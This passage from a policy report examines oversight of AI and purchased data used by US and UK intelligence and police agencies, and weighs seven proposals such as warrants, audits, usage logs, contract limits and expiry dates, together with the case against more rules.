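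The White House accord of September 2026 does not answer that question either. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee. These checks concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. His account mentions no limit on surveillance by government customers, and the accord is voluntary.

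#### The United Kingdom

Britain checks intelligence agencies' use of AI mainly through its controls on surveillance powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept communications normally needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge. The commissioners authorise or inspect the use of such powers by more than 600 public authorities, including the intelligence services and police, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025).

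Computer Weekly reports that a panel of six experts advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, on surveillance technology. His office, IPCO (2025), published two documents on AI and investigatory powers in spring 2025.

The Act also requires the intelligence services to get a warrant to keep and examine a "bulk personal dataset", one mostly about people of no interest to them. This applies to bought data too. Amendments passed in 2024 set lighter rules for data in which people have little expectation of privacy, and require a warrant to examine a dataset that stays on another organisation's computers. These rules do not cover the police. Interface still finds that British law, like that of the three other countries it reviewed, lacks coherent rules for commercial data from purchase to deletion.

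### Seven proposals

#### Warrants for purchased data

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop US agencies from buying data without a warrant. Interface proposes that European intelligence agencies also be required to get warrants, including when they search data on a supplier's servers.

A warrant requirement would have made the most difference to phone location data. ICE would have had to persuade a judge before searching the records it obtained with a Webloc licence. But the requirement would not have affected ICE's use of Medicaid or voter records, which came from other public bodies.

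Agencies object that a warrant requires grounds for suspicion, but that they often need the data to find a suspect in the first place. This is a serious problem when an analyst is looking for an unknown spy among the phones near a military base, but it matters less for ordinary crime. Tucson's police already knew when and where the burglaries they were investigating took place, and police in *Chatrie* used similar information about a robbery to obtain a warrant.

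#### Approval by elected representatives

In 2016 the ACLU began a campaign for city laws on police surveillance, and more than twenty cities and counties have passed one. Under a typical ordinance, before police acquire a technology they must publish a report on its likely effects and a policy for its use, and get the council's approval. They must also report each year on how they used it. Such an ordinance would have required a vote on Clearview's free trials, because it covers free products too, and on the Oregon sheriff's $7-a-month face searches.

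The evidence on compliance is mixed and comes mostly from individual cities. During the 2020 protests, San Francisco police watched live video from a business district's cameras without the approval that the city's ordinance appeared to require. Three activists sued, but a judge ruled for the city because police had used the cameras before the ordinance took effect. In 2024 voters loosened the law, so police can now use a new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. San Diego passed a strict ordinance in 2022, found it had several hundred existing technologies to review, and narrowed the law in 2024.

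An ordinance also depends on councillors understanding what they approve, and it does not bind neighbouring forces or federal agencies.

Intelligence agencies cannot explain every purchase at a public meeting, so Brunette suggests that independent expert bodies approve them instead. Sixteen of the EU's 27 members already have such bodies, following a Canadian model. Experts can examine secret contracts and may understand the technology better than politicians, but voters cannot remove them if they approve too much.

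#### An independent audit before funding

Congress could apply the condition it set for CAPPS II to AI systems that affect large numbers of people, withholding money until an auditor outside the agency confirms that the system meets specified requirements. Nguyen proposes a milder version, with Congress funding independent evaluation and writing the new memorandum's main safeguards into law.

Mobile Fortify, the face-matching app used by immigration officers, would have been a good candidate for an outside audit. An auditor could have asked how often the app was wrong on photographs taken in the street, and what an officer should do when two scans of one woman gave two names. The outside auditors in the White House accord would not ask these questions, because they check the developer's controls, not how an agency uses the product.

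However, an audit takes time, and a supplier may replace the model soon after it passes. Auditors could repeat a fixed set of tests on each new version, which would be much quicker than starting again. The law would also have to cover trials, since TSA tested its systems on real passengers' records while the funding ban was in force.

#### Published impact assessments

Federal agencies already have to assess the privacy effects of many systems, and the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems affect people's rights. The Act makes police register these systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

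Since 2020, New York City has required its police to publish policies on their surveillance tools. City investigators found in 2022 that the police had grouped different technologies together and described them in general terms. An agency can therefore satisfy the law without revealing much.

If Homeland Security agencies had assessed phone location data before buying it, the public argument might have started years earlier. The law already required an assessment, but the agencies bought the data without one. A stronger rule would bar an agency from spending money on a system until it had published the assessment. Even then, an accurate assessment may disclose a harmful practice without stopping it, as ICE's assessment of social media monitoring appears to have done.

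#### Usage logs open to outside auditors

Interface wants agencies to give oversight bodies comprehensive logs, a list of every database they use, and access to the places where the data is stored. Overseers could also compel companies to provide information. Flock's search logs show how useful such records can be. An outside auditor with access to Palantir's logs at ICE might have found the misdirected Medicaid data before the states' lawyers raised it in court.

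Language model logs could be more informative than Flock's because a user has to tell the model what to look for. Flock's logs may contain only a vague reason for a search.

The number of requests would make auditing difficult. Suppose half a million people each send ten requests a day through GenAI.mil, for a total of 5 million, and an auditor reads 2,000 chosen at random. If one request in a thousand is improper, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86 per cent. But if the only improper requests are ten that an analyst made about a former partner, the chance is about 0.4 per cent. Random checks can therefore detect a widespread practice, but finding individual abuse requires targeted searches, such as for the names of employees' relatives.

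A complete log would also show whom an agency suspects and why, so it would be valuable to a foreign spy. Agencies could keep it on their own secure systems and let cleared auditors inspect it there. The public would then learn less than it does from Flock's logs, unless the auditors could publish their findings.

#### Limits written into contracts

The purchasing agency can add limits to a contract without waiting for new legislation. Guidance from the Executive Office of the President advises agencies to prevent suppliers from using agency data to improve their commercial products without permission. Such a limit would address the kind of advantage that Chinese facial recognition companies probably gained from police data. But the guidance does not cover national security systems, and an agency could still give permission.

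The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how hard it is for one company to insist on a limit that its customer opposes. White House policy now also requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. A written promise not to track Americans could still be compatible with that policy, since it need not give the supplier any technical control over the system.

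But outsiders cannot enforce such a promise, and the agency and supplier can change it in private. Congress could require certain limits in every contract and let an inspector general check them, which would prevent agencies from choosing whichever supplier restricted them least.

#### Expiry dates

Expiry dates force a legislature or council to decide again whether an agency may use a tool, this time with evidence of how the agency has used it. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. Flock's contracts had a similar effect, because councils that had learned about immigration searches could refuse to renew them. ICE kept adding money and work to its Palantir contract. A fixed end date that also applied to additions would have made the agency justify the whole system again.

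Section 702's expiry date gave privacy advocates leverage, but collection continued after the date passed. Legislators may also renew a power without much scrutiny because they fear blame for an attack. An expiry date is more effective if the agency must first publish an independent review and the law specifies what happens to the data when the authority ends.

### Rules for a model with many purposes

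Most of these proposals rely on someone being able to describe what a tool is for. Under the AI Act, an organisation that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the developer's duties. But this rule is hard to apply when each request can have a new purpose.

Legislators could instead require approval for certain data, tasks or amounts of analysis. The rules in the table are illustrations.

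| Basis for approval | Example of a rule | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Data set | An independent body must approve before any model reads bought location records | Inferring people's movements from other data, such as their posts |
| Task | Translating a document needs no approval, but ranking people by suspicion does | Asking for a "summary" that amounts to a ranking |
| Scale | Analysing more than 1,000 people's records needs approval | Dividing a large search into small ones |

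Approval by dataset is the easiest to enforce, because an agency can block access to the records whichever model its staff use, even an open-weight one. Britain already approves bulk datasets this way, through warrants that expire unless the agency renews them.

But controls on single data sets do not stop an agency from combining several that it lawfully holds. The German constitutional judgment therefore required stronger justification for more intrusive analysis, which is a form of approval by task. Approval by task would also separate training a model from searching for people. A British review quoted by Interface says that intelligence services use whole datasets to build models without looking for individual records. That may justify easier approval for training, but that approval should not let analysts search the same data for suspects later.

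Limits on scale address how easily an agency can now read everything. An agency could search one suspect's messages under an ordinary warrant but would need further approval to search a whole city's. To prevent analysts from avoiding the limit by splitting a large search into small ones, the software would have to count how many different people's records they examined over a period such as a month. Scale limits would not stop a police chief who tracks one former girlfriend, so logs would also be necessary.

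A combined rule could let a model do most office work, such as translating foreign news or drafting a parking notice, without special permission. A request to rank the owners of 40,000 phones as possible spies would need approval on all three grounds. Cases in between, such as summarising 500 people's public posts before a demonstration, would be harder to judge. Officials would need examples from the approving body, and some would still guess wrongly.

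### The case against more rules

The White House memorandum argues that earlier governments slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", while competitors used it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The concern about delay is reasonable. If a foreign intelligence service can search its intercepts with a new model within days and an American agency needs a year of approvals, the American agency may miss a threat that its rival would have found. The harm is also hard to measure, because nobody can be sure what the agency would have found without the delay.

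This is a stronger argument against slow approval of models than against limits on searching people's records at home. Requiring a warrant for Americans' location data would not stop an agency from using the latest model on a foreign army's communications. Foreign intelligence and domestic searches overlap when a foreign spy works inside the country, which is one reason to allow urgent searches with approval soon afterwards, as the AI Act does for live face scanning.

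Britain offers some evidence that intelligence agencies can work with prior approval. Its agencies need a judicial commissioner's consent to use their most intrusive powers. The minister's statement in Parallel Parliament describes the commissioner's report for 2024 as positive about how authorities had used their powers, but the statement covers compliance and does not show whether approval delayed or prevented useful operations.

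Agencies can also replace strict suppliers with less careful ones, and the Pentagon readily found other companies to replace Google and Anthropic. A law that binds the agency avoids much of this problem, because the same limits apply whichever supplier it uses. But expensive audits could still favour large companies and leave a small supplier with a safer product little chance of competing.

Slow rules may also lead officials to use tools without their superiors' knowledge, as some police did with Clearview and Copilot. An agency that bans unapproved chatbots therefore needs to give staff an approved one that works well enough for them to use.
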